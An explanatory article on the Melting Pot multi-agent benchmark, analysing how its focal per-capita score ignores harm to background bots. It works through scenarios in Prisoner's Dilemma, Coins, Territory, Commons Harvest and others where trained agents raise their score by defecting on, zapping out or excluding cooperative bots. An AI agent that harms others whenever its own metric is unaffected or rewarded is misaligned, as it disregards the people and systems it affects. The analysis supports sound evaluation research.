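# Harm to background players in Melting Pot scoring

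## What does Melting Pot score, and who are the background players?

Melting Pot is a suite of multi-agent games that Google DeepMind released in 2021 to test how trained AI agents fare among players they have never met. Its score is the average reward of the trained agents alone. Harm that those agents do to the other players therefore lowers the score only when it also lowers the agents' own reward.

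The agents are programs trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. At each step of a game, an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward, which may be zero or negative. The total reward over one play of the game, or episode, is the return. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns past observations into the next action, to increase the return. When several agents share a game, each has its own reward and policy, and whether an action is good for one depends on what the others do. An agent that plays well with its training partners can fail badly with new ones.

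Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built the suite to expose that kind of failure. Researchers test image classifiers on pictures that weren't in the training data. Doing the same for game-playing agents is laborious, because a new test environment takes about as much work to build as a new computer game. But the other players are part of an agent's environment, so researchers can create a new test by changing the co-players in an existing game.

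### Substrates and scenarios

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The substrate is the game itself, with its map, objects, rules and rewards but no players. Formally, it is a partially observable general-sum Markov game. The next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, each player observes only part of the state, and the players' rewards need not add up to a fixed total. Agents are not given the rules, and in most substrates each player sees an 88 by 88 pixel image of a small area that lies mostly in front of it.

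Clean Up, for example, is a substrate for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard, and eating one earns a reward of 1. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it, and cleaning earns no reward. They can also fire a beam ("zapping") that removes any player it hits for 50 steps. In the short run, each player does best by eating while somebody else cleans.

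The agents under test are the focal population. Their developers can train them on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. The background population consists of bots, which are pre-trained co-players that the focal agents never meet in training. Each scenario puts a set number of focal agents and bots in the same substrate, and researchers use it only for testing. The focal agents cannot retrain after they meet the bots. They also cannot rely on a fixed division of labour, because the protocol draws a policy for each focal place independently, so a population that depends on one specialist cleaner may get three cleaners or none.

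### How the designers make the bots

The designer of a bot starts with a behaviour, such as "cleans the river and rarely eats", and looks for a reward that will produce it. This is often easy because the game software records events such as one player zapping another or eating an apple, and the designer can attach an extra training reward, called a pseudoreward, to any of them. After training, the designer runs each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejects it if it has not learned the intended behaviour.

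*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), the report on the suite's second version, describes many such bots. Some scenarios of Commons Harvest, a game in which a patch of apples never grows back once players have picked it bare, contain "pacifists". These bots lost reward in training whenever they fired the zapping beam, and they learned never to fire it. In a variant where two players must guard a room of apples together, the "good partners" lost a lot of reward in training for crossing to their partner's side. The aggressive bots of Territory, where players earn reward by painting walls in their own colour, were trained less directly. They received the game's ordinary reward but trained alongside bots that earned extra for zapping, and they learned to fight while still competing for walls.

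When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the designers build what they call a puppet. They train one network to pursue several goals, switching the goal at random and rewarding the network for following it. They then write a short script that chooses the goal during play in response to events. For example, one Clean Up puppet cleans only when other players are cleaning. Google DeepMind's documentation for adding scenarios describes the same two kinds of bot, plain trained models and puppets, and leaves open how the plain models are trained.

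The pseudorewards apply only during training. In a test episode, a bot collects the substrate's ordinary reward, as a focal agent does, so its return could be recorded. That return may have little to do with what the designers trained the bot to do. The altruistic bots in Clean Up, for example, spend most of their time in the river and seldom eat, so they will earn little whichever focal agents join them. A low background return is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. It has to be compared with what the same bots would have earned with different focal agents.

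### The formula

Suppose a substrate has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal. Let $c_i$ be 1 if player $i$ is focal and 0 if player $i$ is a bot, and let $R_i$ be the total reward that player $i$ collects in an episode. Melting Pot's primary metric, the focal per-capita return, is then

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance events in the game and the draw of policies for the seats. Each bot's return is multiplied by zero in the sum, and the sum is divided by $m$ rather than $N$. The bots' behaviour affects the result only by changing the focal players' returns.

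One Clean Up scenario puts three focal players with four altruistic bots. The returns below are invented to show the arithmetic for single episodes.

| | Returns of the 3 focal players | Returns of the 4 bots | Focal per-capita return | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode A | 90, 60, 30 | 12, 8, 6, 4 | 60 | 210 |
| Episode B | 90, 60, 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60 | 180 |

In both episodes the three focal players collect 180 in total, so the score is 180 / 3 = 60. In episode A the bots collect another 30, which brings the collective return, the sum over all seven players, to 210. In episode B the bots collect nothing, perhaps because of something the focal players did, but this does not change the score.

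The mean also doesn't show how the focal players share their reward. Returns of 60, 60 and 60 would give the same mean of 60. Agapiou and colleagues regret that in Commons Harvest, agents who learned to take turns in a closed room of apples, and so shared the harvest more equally, would score no higher for it under the current metric.

Published comparisons usually rescale the raw score so that games with very different rewards can be shown on one chart. The rescaled score still excludes the bots' returns.

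### Visitors, residents and copies

The number of players the metric leaves out depends on the scenario. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, and scenarios usually test whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's habits. Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game for sixteen players, has one such scenario. Berries of one colour ripen faster the more of the map that colour covers, so everyone gains if the group settles on a single colour. Four focal agents, who earn more from red berries, join twelve bots that persistently plant green. Leibo and colleagues explain that the four should plant green, since holding out for red can only leave everyone worse off. If they hold out, the score drops by what the four lose, but it does not include the bots' losses.

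In resident mode, by contrast, the focal players are the majority, and the test is whether their way of cooperating still works when a few strangers are present. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal players have to keep the river clean while three bots eat apples and never help. The 2021 suite also has scenarios split evenly between focal and background players, such as an eight-player version of rock, paper, scissors.

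The 2021 paper adds a universalization mode, which has no bots. The tester draws one policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every seat, to answer the question "how would you like it if everyone behaved like you?" Free riders do badly in Clean Up under this test, because nobody cleans. Since every player is focal, the mean includes every victim's loss, so a policy of zapping whoever comes near would be scored on all the harm it does. However, the protocol in the 2022 report describes only resident and visitor modes, and the list of aims on Google DeepMind's repository page for the project no longer includes universalization.

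### Why the designers chose this metric

Leibo and colleagues introduce the purpose of the suite with the example of a manufacturer that wants to build a fleet of self-driving cars, each acting on its own. The manufacturer does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes, or will sell so well that they soon make up most of the traffic. The share could change from one day to the next, for instance if a competitor recalls its product. So the cars must do well in situations where drivers depend on one another, cope with strangers (many of them human), and still work if everyone drives as they do.

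In the protocol's terms, the company's cars are the focal population and everybody else on the road is the background population. Visitor mode corresponds to the first months on the market, and resident mode to commercial success. The score is how well the company's own cars do on average.

The fleet's average journey time would reflect some bad driving. *Melting Pot*, the post that announced the suite (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), points out that each car has an incentive to get its own passenger there quickly, and that cars competing in this way can produce congestion that slows everyone down, including the rest of the fleet. But a car that forces its way through a junction, making a stranger brake hard and wait, doesn't lengthen the fleet's average journey and may shorten it. The manufacturer can use the metric to judge whether its cars will work among strangers, but the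 metric doesn't measure how the cars affect those strangers.

Melting Pot's designers preferred the focal mean because they wanted a "rigorous and clearly interpretable evaluation metric" that would reveal unsolved problems and let researchers compare algorithms. Most of the algorithms under test train agents to collect reward, and the focal mean measures how much they collect among unfamiliar players. It also doesn't require researchers to decide how much a bot's loss should weigh against a focal agent's gain.

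Agapiou and colleagues add a more technical reason, that many other sensible-looking metrics fail somewhere in such a varied suite. For example, the collective return is always zero in a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other side's loss. When two players meet in the suite's version of rock, paper, scissors, the winner gains at most 1 and the loser loses the same amount. A superb agent and a hopeless one would get the same collective return, so the metric could not rank them.

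This is a good argument against using the collective return as the common measure, but it supports little else. Agapiou and colleagues report that a clear majority of the scenarios have mixed incentives, neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative, and in those games the collective return does vary with what the players do. The argument also gives no reason not to record the bots' returns next to the main score. The designers did not think it did either, since in both papers they go straight on to propose measuring the background population's per-capita return as a secondary metric.

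Rankings are still based on the focal mean. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023. It defines social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, including those of the bots, and uses this to determine which behaviour counts as cooperative. But the competition ranked entrants by focal per-capita return.

### The suite today

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 replaced all of them and brought the totals to over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, an update in June 2024 added the scenarios and bots from the competition. The latest version listed there, 2.4.0, corrected the bot in one of those scenarios and deleted another as a duplicate. Google DeepMind says on its repository page that there are over 256 scenarios and that it will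 keep maintaining and extending the project. Ecosyste.ms' repository data for late summer 2025 show that the project was not archived and was last changed on 1 August.

Researchers still use Melting Pot. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), a paper on controlling many game characters with one shared policy, runs its method on three substrates from version 2.4.0, including Clean Up. *Beyond the high score* (2025), which re-analyses the competition results, uses the same focal per-capita return. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) applies the split between substrate and background population to agents built on language models, rather than agents that learn from pixels, and tests each strategy once as the majority and once as the minority.

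## When does harm to a background player change the score?

Harm to a bot changes the score only when it changes what the focal players earn, because the formula doesn't count the bots' returns. Two focal populations that earn the same total in a scenario therefore get the same score, whatever they do to the bots.

Leibo and colleagues define a scenario as a smaller game for the $m$ focal players alone, in which the bots' fixed policies become part of the rules that determine what happens next. This game contains no rewards for bots, so a bot has the same standing as the polluted river in Clean Up. A focal agent has to take account of it only because it affects the agent's own reward.

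### Profitable, free and costly harm

Harm here means a loss of reward, or removal from the game, that a focal policy causes a bot relative to a stated reference policy. In the examples below, the reference policy is to cooperate. Let $\Delta F$ be the change in focal per-capita return when the focal players switch from the reference policy to the policy under test, and let $\Delta B$ be the change in background per-capita return. When $\Delta B$ is negative, the bots are worse off on average, and there are three possibilities for the focal players:

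- If $\Delta F > 0$, the harm is profitable and the score rises.
- If $\Delta F = 0$, the harm is free and the score stays the same.
- If $\Delta F < 0$, the harm is costly and the score falls.

Harm to background players lowers the score only when it also lowers the focal players' own return, and the score drops by the amount the focal players lose. If a policy reduces each background player's return by 100 and each focal player's return by 1, the score falls by 1.

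Agents trained on their own reward face the same incentives. They tend to learn harmful behavior that raises their reward, if they discover it, and to drop harmful behavior that lowers it. They have no incentive to commit or avoid harm that leaves their reward unchanged.

### Three games against a bot that always cooperates

In three of the games that Agapiou and colleagues describe, a focal agent gains reward by harming a cooperative bot. The table shows what happens when the agent stops cooperating with the bot. The Coins figures assume an episode with 100 coins, and the other two rows are for a single encounter.

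| Game | Focal agent's return | Bot's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 → 75 | 50 → −25 | 100 → 50 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 → 5 | 3 → 0 | 6 → 5 |
| Chicken | 3 → 5 | 3 → 2 | 6 → 7 |

In Coins, two players pick up coins that appear at random places in a room. Each coin is equally likely to be in either player's colour. A player gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The cooperative bot collects only coins of its own colour.

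Suppose 50 coins of each colour appear. If the focal agent also keeps to its own colour, each player earns 50. If the agent takes all its own coins and half of the bot's, it earns 50 + 25 = 75. The bot collects its remaining 25 coins but loses 2 for each of the 25 the agent took, so it ends with 25 − 50 = −25. Each coin taken from the bot therefore adds 1 to the agent's total and lowers the bot's by 3, which is the 1 it would have earned plus the penalty of 2. The score includes the agent's gain of 25 but not the bot's loss of 75.

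In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Melting Pot turns this into a game on a map. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when one player zaps another, both get points based on the tokens they carry. A mixture of tokens counts as a mixture of the two choices.

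Each player starts with one token of each kind, so no player's strategy is completely pure. If both players collect five more tokens before they meet, switching to defection raises the agent's payoff from about 2.8 to 4.2 and lowers the bot's from about 2.8 to 0.6. The calculations below use the pure payoffs, which are simpler and lead to the same conclusions.

Chicken works the same way, with the choices "dove" and "hawk". Two doves get 3 each and two hawks get nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2. If an agent switches from dove to hawk against a bot that always plays dove, the agent gains 2 and the bot loses 1, so the focal score and the collective return would both rise. Of the quantities in the table, only the bot's return falls in all three games.

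Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge these incentives. In their notes on Coins, they write that an agent paired with a cooperator maximises its score by ignoring coin colour. They say much the same about defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and playing hawk in Chicken. They add that a focal agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot know in advance that its partner will cooperate unconditionally. If the agent defects to find out, it may be playing with a bot that defects in return.

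### Retaliation

Some bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until somebody defects on them, then defect for the rest of the episode, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Suppose a focal agent plays $n$ rounds with such a bot. Cooperating throughout earns the agent $3n$. Defecting throughout earns it 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining $n-1$ rounds, or $n+4$ in total. Defection therefore earns less when $3n > n+4$, or $n > 2$.

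| Rounds | Agent's return if it cooperates | Agent's return if it defects | Bot's return if the agent cooperates | Bot's return if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 50 | 150 | 54 | 150 | 49 |

Always defecting against this bot raises the agent's score over one round, leaves it unchanged over two and lowers it over three or more. Over two rounds, the agent earns 6 whether it always cooperates or always defects, so the two policies get the same score, even though the bot earns 6 if the agent cooperates and 1 if it defects. The two-player version of the game usually has more than 50 rounds, so always defecting lowers the score a lot there.

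An agent could still cooperate for most of the episode and defect only in the last round, when the bot has no time left to respond. That would earn the agent $3n+2$ and reduce the bot's reward by 3. Leibo and colleagues suggested roughly this strategy for the 2021 game, in which every episode lasted 1,000 steps. Version 2.0 makes it much harder because episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then have a one-in-ten chance of ending after every further 100 steps, so the agent cannot tell which round will be the last.

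Many bots also tolerate some harm before they retaliate, and harm below that threshold still raises the focal score. One scenario of eight-player Chicken has a single focal agent and seven bots that play dove until they have met a hawk twice. Agapiou and colleagues advise playing hawk once against each bot and dove from then on. The agent then gets 14 more reward than if it always played dove, and the bots together get 7 less.

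One of the Coins bots retaliates only when its partner takes three of its coins within 150 steps. Agapiou and colleagues write that the focal agent does best by taking none of them. But under the rule as they describe it, an agent could take two of the bot's coins in every 150 steps without retaliation.

In games with more than two players, much of the damage from retaliation can fall on other bots. Leibo and colleagues explain that their grim-trigger bots do not single out the player who defected. Once a bot switches to defection, it defects on everyone it meets, which sets off more bots, and soon all of them are defecting. Each bot then gets 1 instead of 3 from an encounter with another bot. With one focal agent among seven bots, the score includes the agent's share of this loss but omits the bots' shares.

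The 2021 results suggest that retaliation was a weak deterrent in that version of the game. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a "prosocial" variant on the average reward of all players. The self-interested agents had evidently learned to defect, because copies of one such agent earned only 7.1 each when they played one another, against 19.1 for prosocial copies. When one agent joined seven bots that switched to defection after two offences, the self-interested agents earned 52.3 and the prosocial ones 8.7. When the bots switched after a single offence, the self-interested agents' return fell to 32.9, still far above the prosocial agents' 9.1.

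The rules of the 2021 game probably explain much of this. The player who earned less in an encounter left the game for 200 steps, while the other kept its tokens and carried on. A defector could therefore go from one cooperator to the next and meet each only a few times, so cooperators had little opportunity to retaliate. The prosocial agents' return of 8.7 is about three payoffs of 3, which suggests that they also took part in few encounters. The gap between 52.3 and 8.7 therefore doesn't measure only the value of defecting. Version 2.0 removes both players for a short time after every encounter, so a defector no longer has this advantage.

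### Losing a useful partner

Harm can also lower the score without retaliation if the focal agent needs the bot's help. In Boat Race, six players repeatedly cross a river to reach apples on the other side, and each boat needs two rowers. A rower can paddle or flail. When both paddle together, the boat moves one place every three steps. When either one flails, the boat has a 10% chance of moving one place, whatever the other does. A player who paddles while the partner flails loses 0.5.

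One scenario puts a single focal agent among five bots that always paddle. If the agent flails at every step, the boat takes about ten steps to move one place instead of three. The agent's own return falls because it reaches the apples later. Its partner could lose 0.5 at each of those ten steps, or about 5 for every place the boat moves. Agapiou and colleagues say that flailing brings the focal agent a lower reward on average "while causing large negative rewards to their partner".

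The score falls here, but by much less than the bot loses. In a similar scenario with five focal players and one paddling bot, Agapiou and colleagues call flailing a reasonable strategy that is only a bit worse than paddling. The lower score also doesn't identify the cause, because an agent that paddles badly and an agent that makes its partner bear the loss could end up with the same focal return.

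### Attacks on other focal players

An agent that harms everyone it meets will also harm any other focal players. Their losses do count towards the score, so the effect on the score depends heavily on how many focal players the scenario has.

In an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma where players meet at random and the bots always cooperate, let $p$ be the probability that a focal player's next partner is also focal. If focal players cooperate with everyone, each earns 3 per encounter. If they defect on everyone, each earns 1 from a focal partner and 5 from a bot, for an average of $p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$, which is more than 3 only when $p$ is below one half. If they cooperate with each other and defect only on bots, each earns an average of $3p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 2p$.

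The next table shows the average focal payoff per encounter for three mixes of players. In the last column, every player runs the same policy, as in the universalization mode of the 2021 suite.

| Focal policy | 1 focal player, 7 bots | 6 focal players, 2 bots | 8 copies, no bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defects on everyone | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.00 |
| Defects only on bots | 5.00 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

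Defecting on everyone gives the lone visitor the highest possible payoff, but it does badly in a group of mostly focal players and even worse among copies of itself. Leibo and colleagues' results show the same reversal, although defecting on a cooperator gave a reward of only 4 in their game. When one focal agent joined seven cooperative bots, the self-interested A3C agents earned 30.9 and the prosocial variant 5.7. With six focal agents and two cooperative bots, the prosocial agents earned 13.7 and the self-interested agents 10.7.

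### Harm aimed only at strangers

The policy that defects only on bots has the highest payoff in every column of the table, alone or tied. Yet a bot that meets a focal player with this policy gets 0, just as it would from a player who defects on everyone. Resident mode and universalization lower the score for indiscriminate harm because focal players are among the victims, but they don't lower it for harm to bots alone. Universalization can't detect that harm because its test includes no bots.

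Selective harm can still lower the focal players' score if the bots retaliate or the focal players lose useful partners. But if the bots do not respond and the focal players do not need them, there is no score penalty for an agent that harms strangers while treating its own population well. In the 2021 paper, Leibo and colleagues write that in the scenario with six focal agents and two cooperative bots, a focal population will do well by defecting on the two bots but should "take care to identify them specifically", since defecting on everyone would lower its overall score.

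An agent has to recognise the bots before it can do this. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, each player keeps one colour for the whole episode, but the colours change between episodes, so an agent cannot memorise which colours belong to bots and has to judge each player by its behaviour. None of the agents that Leibo and colleagues tested seems to have managed to do so. Even agents trained directly on this scenario, each for its own reward, earned 11.5, less than the 13.7 earned by prosocial agents that had not encountered the bots in training.

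That is evidence about the training methods of 2021, and an agent that succeeded would still score higher. Some entrants to the 2023 contest built agents that distinguished teammates from strangers. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, which compares focal and background returns for the top 12 teams, supports using other metrics alongside the focal mean.

With fewer bots, focal players gain less from selective harm, but each bot is harmed just as much. Version 2.0 has a scenario with seven focal players and one cooperative bot. Under the same assumptions as in the table, defecting only on the bot would raise the focal payoff from 3 to about 3.29 per encounter and lower the bot's from 3 to 0. Agapiou and colleagues note that most of the focal return in this scenario depends on how well the focal players cooperate with one another.

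### Normalised scores and exploiters

To rescale raw scores for comparison across games, Leibo and colleagues use min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest-scoring agent in each scenario to 0 and the highest to 1. An agent with a raw score of $x$ gets

$$s = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

The lowest raw score often comes from an agent that picks its actions at random. The highest often comes from an "exploiter", an agent that the researchers train directly on the test scenario to maximise its own reward. Unlike the agents under test, the exploiter trains against the same bots it will face in the test. Its score is a rough estimate of the best possible score.

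The 2021 scenario with one focal agent and seven unconditional cooperators shows the effect this ceiling can have. V-MPO and OPRE are two other reinforcement learning algorithms. The raw scores come from the paper, and the normalised scores are calculated from them using the formula.

| Agent | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 55.7 | 1.00 |
| A3C | 30.9 | 0.54 |
| OPRE | 28.2 | 0.49 |
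| V-MPO | 21.3 | 0.36 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 6.0 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial A3C | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 5.5 | 0.07 |
| Random | 1.9 | 0.00 |

Leibo and colleagues say that a rational visitor's objective in this scenario is to exploit the bots, and an agent trained to do so sets the score of 1. The prosocial agents score close to the random agent. As with the grim-trigger bots, this is probably partly because they take part in few encounters. But a cooperating agent as active as the exploiter would also score below 1. At 4 per encounter, the exploiter's 55.7 corresponds to about 14 encounters. Fourteen rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 each would earn 42, or about 0.75 after normalisation. A reader who saw only the 0.75 might conclude that the agent still had something to learn, when it fell short because it would not defect on cooperators.

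Normalisation doesn't create this incentive. It rescales and shifts the raw scores without changing their order within a scenario, so harm raises, lowers or doesn't change the normalised score whenever it does the same to the raw score. But normalisation does make the exploiter's behaviour look like the standard to aim for.

Exploiters are not always the best agents, however. Leibo and colleagues found two reasons why exploiters failed. In some competitive games, such as King of the Hill, the bots were too strong for an untrained agent to learn against. In one such scenario the exploiter scored −991, while V-MPO agents that had practised against opponents of their own level scored 628. In other games, such as Clean Up, the focal players had to cooperate, and the exploiters were too selfish to do so. With four focal players and three bots that never clean, the exploiters scored 0 and prosocial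 V-MPO agents scored 28.4.

Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in version 2.0 where an exploiter did no better than random play. For five of them, all in a version of rock, paper, scissors, they used a different algorithm to train a replacement, which did well. When the exploiter fails, the best tested agent sets the upper bound for scoring, so ordinary agents can look close to optimal.

A very low score at the bottom of the scale can also make normalised scores misleading. In Coins, the random agent had a large negative score. If random play scored −100 and the best agent scored 50, for example, an agent that earned nothing would get a normalised score of 0.67. Agapiou and colleagues warn that their Coins results look strong for this reason, although none of the agents they tested had learned to cooperate. A high normalised score in Coins therefore doesn't show that an agent leaves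 its partner's coins alone.

According to *Beyond the high score*, the organisers of the 2023 contest normalised scores to a fixed scale set by the range of the version 2.0 baselines. An entry could score above 1 by beating the best baseline, or below 0 by doing worse than the worst one.

For games that require cooperation, Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share reward within their group might give a better upper bound. This would probably fix the failure in Clean Up, since each exploiter would gain when the others ate. But if the group included only focal players, sharing reward would give the exploiters no added reason to avoid harming the bots. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with six focal players and two cooperator bots, the best policy for such a group is to defect only on the bots, and that policy would then set the upper bound.

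## Which harmful policies do the published scenarios reward?

Agapiou and colleagues describe every scenario in version 2.0, numbering each game's scenarios from 0. For most scenarios, they also say what a focal agent should do to score well. In many cases the agent should take resources from the bots, shut them out or live off their work. In others the bots retaliate or stop helping, and the agent does best by cooperating. The descriptions give what the designers expect to happen and seldom mention what the bots lose, but each game's rules usually make that clear.

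### Removing players for good

In Territory, the wall-painting game, paint takes 25 steps to dry, and a dry wall gives its owner reward at random, about once every 100 steps. Two hits from the zapping beam remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all of that player's walls become unclaimed. Two hits on a wall destroy it, so nobody can get reward from it again.

Scenario 3 of Territory: Open puts one focal agent among eight bots that do nothing. Agapiou and colleagues describe the situation as "very benign" and call it rational for the agent to claim a very large share of the walls, or all of them if it has already zapped out its potential competitors.

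The agent can get this score without zapping anyone. The bots never paint, so it can claim every wall it reaches while all eight are still in the game. Removing them takes two hits each and gains nothing unless they would later start to compete, which an agent meeting them for the first time cannot rule out. An agent that removes all eight as a precaution could therefore finish with much the same score as one that ignores them. The bots' returns would not distinguish the two agents either, because a bot that never paints earns nothing whether or not it is removed.

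Inert bots also appear in Territory: Inside Out, where five players move into a maze of walls, and in Territory: Rooms, where nine players start in separate rooms. When one inert bot joins a focal majority, the focal players can split the map among eight instead of nine, or four instead of five in Inside Out. According to the notes on all three games, any player can easily zap the bot out. The notes focus on what happens next among the focal players. In Rooms, for example, the player that takes over the bot's territory may hold more than it can defend and tempt its neighbours to invade.

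The bots in scenario 5 of Inside Out have more to lose. One focal agent joins four bots that each claim a moderate territory, mostly tolerate their neighbours and only sometimes defend themselves. Agapiou and colleagues say that the agent can do well by claiming a large territory. It takes nothing from the bots if it paints only unclaimed walls, but it can also paint over theirs. If 1,000 steps remain, each wall it takes lowers the bot's expected reward by 10 and raises the agent's by 9.75, because new paint gives no reward for the first 25 steps. Zapping a bot out of the game ends its rewards and frees all its walls at once. The designers don't recommend this, but it would raise the score if the agent avoided retaliation and then painted the walls.

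In scenario 0 of the 2021 version of Territory: Open, eight focal players met one bot that ran around claiming walls and seldom fired its beam. Leibo and colleagues wrote that the right response was often to remove the bot by zapping it early, so that it couldn't get in the way of the other players "fairly dividing up the resources". Only the focal players got a share. Version 2.0 replaced this bot with one that frequently attacks, which makes zapping it closer to self-defence.

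A visitor can also gain a lot of territory without attacking anyone. The bots in scenario 1 of the 2021 Territory: Rooms fought each other, and Leibo and colleagues thought the best policy was often to wait for a battle and then claim the walls of eliminated players. Exploiters, the agents trained directly on the test scenario, earned 273.4, while the best of the other agents earned 27.3. The score doesn't show how much of the 273.4 came from waiting and how much from attacking.

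Ordinary agents did not always take these opportunities. Agapiou and colleagues found that a random agent did better than some trained agents in two of the easiest version 2.0 scenarios, Rooms with eight inert bots and Inside Out with four tolerant ones. The scenarios reward an agent for taking over the map, but some 2022 agents had not learned to do this among unfamiliar players.

### Keeping bots away from a resource

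In Commons Harvest, players get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and an eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain nearby. With three or more nearby, it has a 2.5% chance of regrowing at each step, so the wait averages 40 steps. The average rises to 200 steps with two apples nearby and 1,000 with one.

In Commons Harvest: Closed, the apples grow in rooms with one entrance, which a single player can guard. Two focal players start scenario 0 inside such rooms. The bots never zap, but they over-harvest if they get in. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal players need to keep the bots out, and that this is relatively easy if they notice them coming.

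Whether this counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the door had been open, the bots would have eaten some of the apples before the room was bare. But controlling the door also protects the apples, because the player who controls it has less reason to take the last apple before somebody else does.

Training results from 2021 suggest that guarding can increase the total harvest. Leibo and colleagues report that self-interested V-MPO agents trained together in the Closed game earned an average of 99.4 each, counting any who were locked out. The prosocial variant, trained on the average reward of all players, earned 26.1. In the Open game, which has no rooms to guard, the self-interested agents earned 16.3 and the prosocial ones 65.7. The prosocial agents may have done badly in the Closed game for other reasons, since shared reward can make it hard for an agent to learn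 which of its actions helped. Still, the self-interested agents' high average is hard to explain unless they preserved the apples.

This argument doesn't show that the bots in the test scenarios benefit. In Commons Harvest: Open, five focal players should zap two over-harvesting pacifist bots whenever the bots come too close to a patch. A bot driven away from a nearly empty patch may come back and eat from it after it has regrown, so the bot's return could rise. But a bot locked out of a room in Commons Harvest: Closed gets nothing from the regrowth there.

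In Commons Harvest: Partnership, each room has two entrances and needs two guards. Agapiou and colleagues say that the visiting bots in scenario 1 harvest sustainably, but that it is still "better for the focal population if they can be excluded". Excluding these bots reserves the apples for the focal players, and is hard to describe as anything but harm. In scenario 4, the bots do over-harvest, and the designers give that as the reason for excluding them.

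They wrote all of these notes assuming that exclusion is the best policy available. They accept that taking turns could produce just as many apples with less inequality, but had never seen agents learn to do this on their own.

Players can also use force to uphold a convention. In scenario 2 of Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game, fourteen focal players meet two bots that may plant a different colour from everyone else. Agapiou and colleagues say the focal players should punish bots that do this. The first hit freezes a bot for 25 steps. A second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and deducts 10 from its reward, as much as it gets from eating five berries of its favourite colour.

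The bots may still gain overall. On each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability $5 \times 10^{-6} \times b$, where $b$ is the number of plants of its colour on the map. When all 348 plants are unripe, about 0.61 berries ripen per step if the plants share one colour, compared with about 0.20 if they are split evenly among three. A single colour thus triples the supply for everyone, and a bot punished early in the episode could recover the 10 it lost.

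The organisers of the 2023 contest also treated some uses of force as part of cooperation. According to *Beyond the high score*, they labelled the test scenarios with cooperative demands that included ostracism and sanctioning. A rule that counted every zap against a focal population would penalise policies the contest was partly designed to test.

### Using up resources and living off the bots

In other scenarios the focal agent never touches a bot, but uses up something the bots also need or leaves the work to them. This suggests harm if a bot ends up worse off than if the agent had stood still for the whole episode, and a failure to help if the bot is worse off only compared with how it would have done had the agent cooperated.

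Factory of the Commons has three players and a stock of blue cubes that never grows back. Sustainable machines turn a cube into an apple and a new cube, while wasteful machines turn a cube into two apples and return no cube. In scenario 0, a focal agent joins two bots that use only the sustainable machines. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the agent would score best by putting all the remaining cubes but one through the wasteful machines, then living off the last cube with a sustainable machine.

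The designers expect the bots to go on replenishing their own supply. If each bot keeps a cube in circulation, it loses little when the agent uses up the spare ones. If the agent takes a cube that a bot would have used again, the agent gains two apples, and the bot loses an apple for every further time it could have run the machine. Both versions of the policy fit the designers' advice, but the second does far more damage. In scenario 3, where the bot is the wasteful player, the designers suggest that two focal players grapple the bot and shove it away from the cubes.

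Externality Mushrooms has five players, and each type of mushroom divides its reward differently. The eater is also frozen while it digests.

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other player | Steps frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 10 |

In scenario 0, one focal agent visits four bots that prefer green mushrooms. Agapiou and colleagues say that a successful agent eats red mushrooms when it can and green ones otherwise, which lets it "exploit the background cooperators". Each time it eats a red mushroom instead of a green one, it gains 0.6 and each of the four bots loses 0.4, so the total reward falls from 2 to 1. Most of the bots' loss is help that they didn't receive. An agent that eats only red mushrooms leaves them only slightly worse off than one that stands still, because they prefer the green ones.

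Scenario 2 has three focal players and two bots that prefer green. The designers say that the focal players can eat nothing but red, since the bots will eat enough green mushrooms to keep the supply going. The reason is less obvious than in scenario 0. A green mushroom eaten by a focal player earns the three focal players 1.2 between them, more than the 1 from a red. But the eater then loses five steps. If it takes $w$ steps to reach the next mushroom of either colour, red gives the focal players more reward per step when

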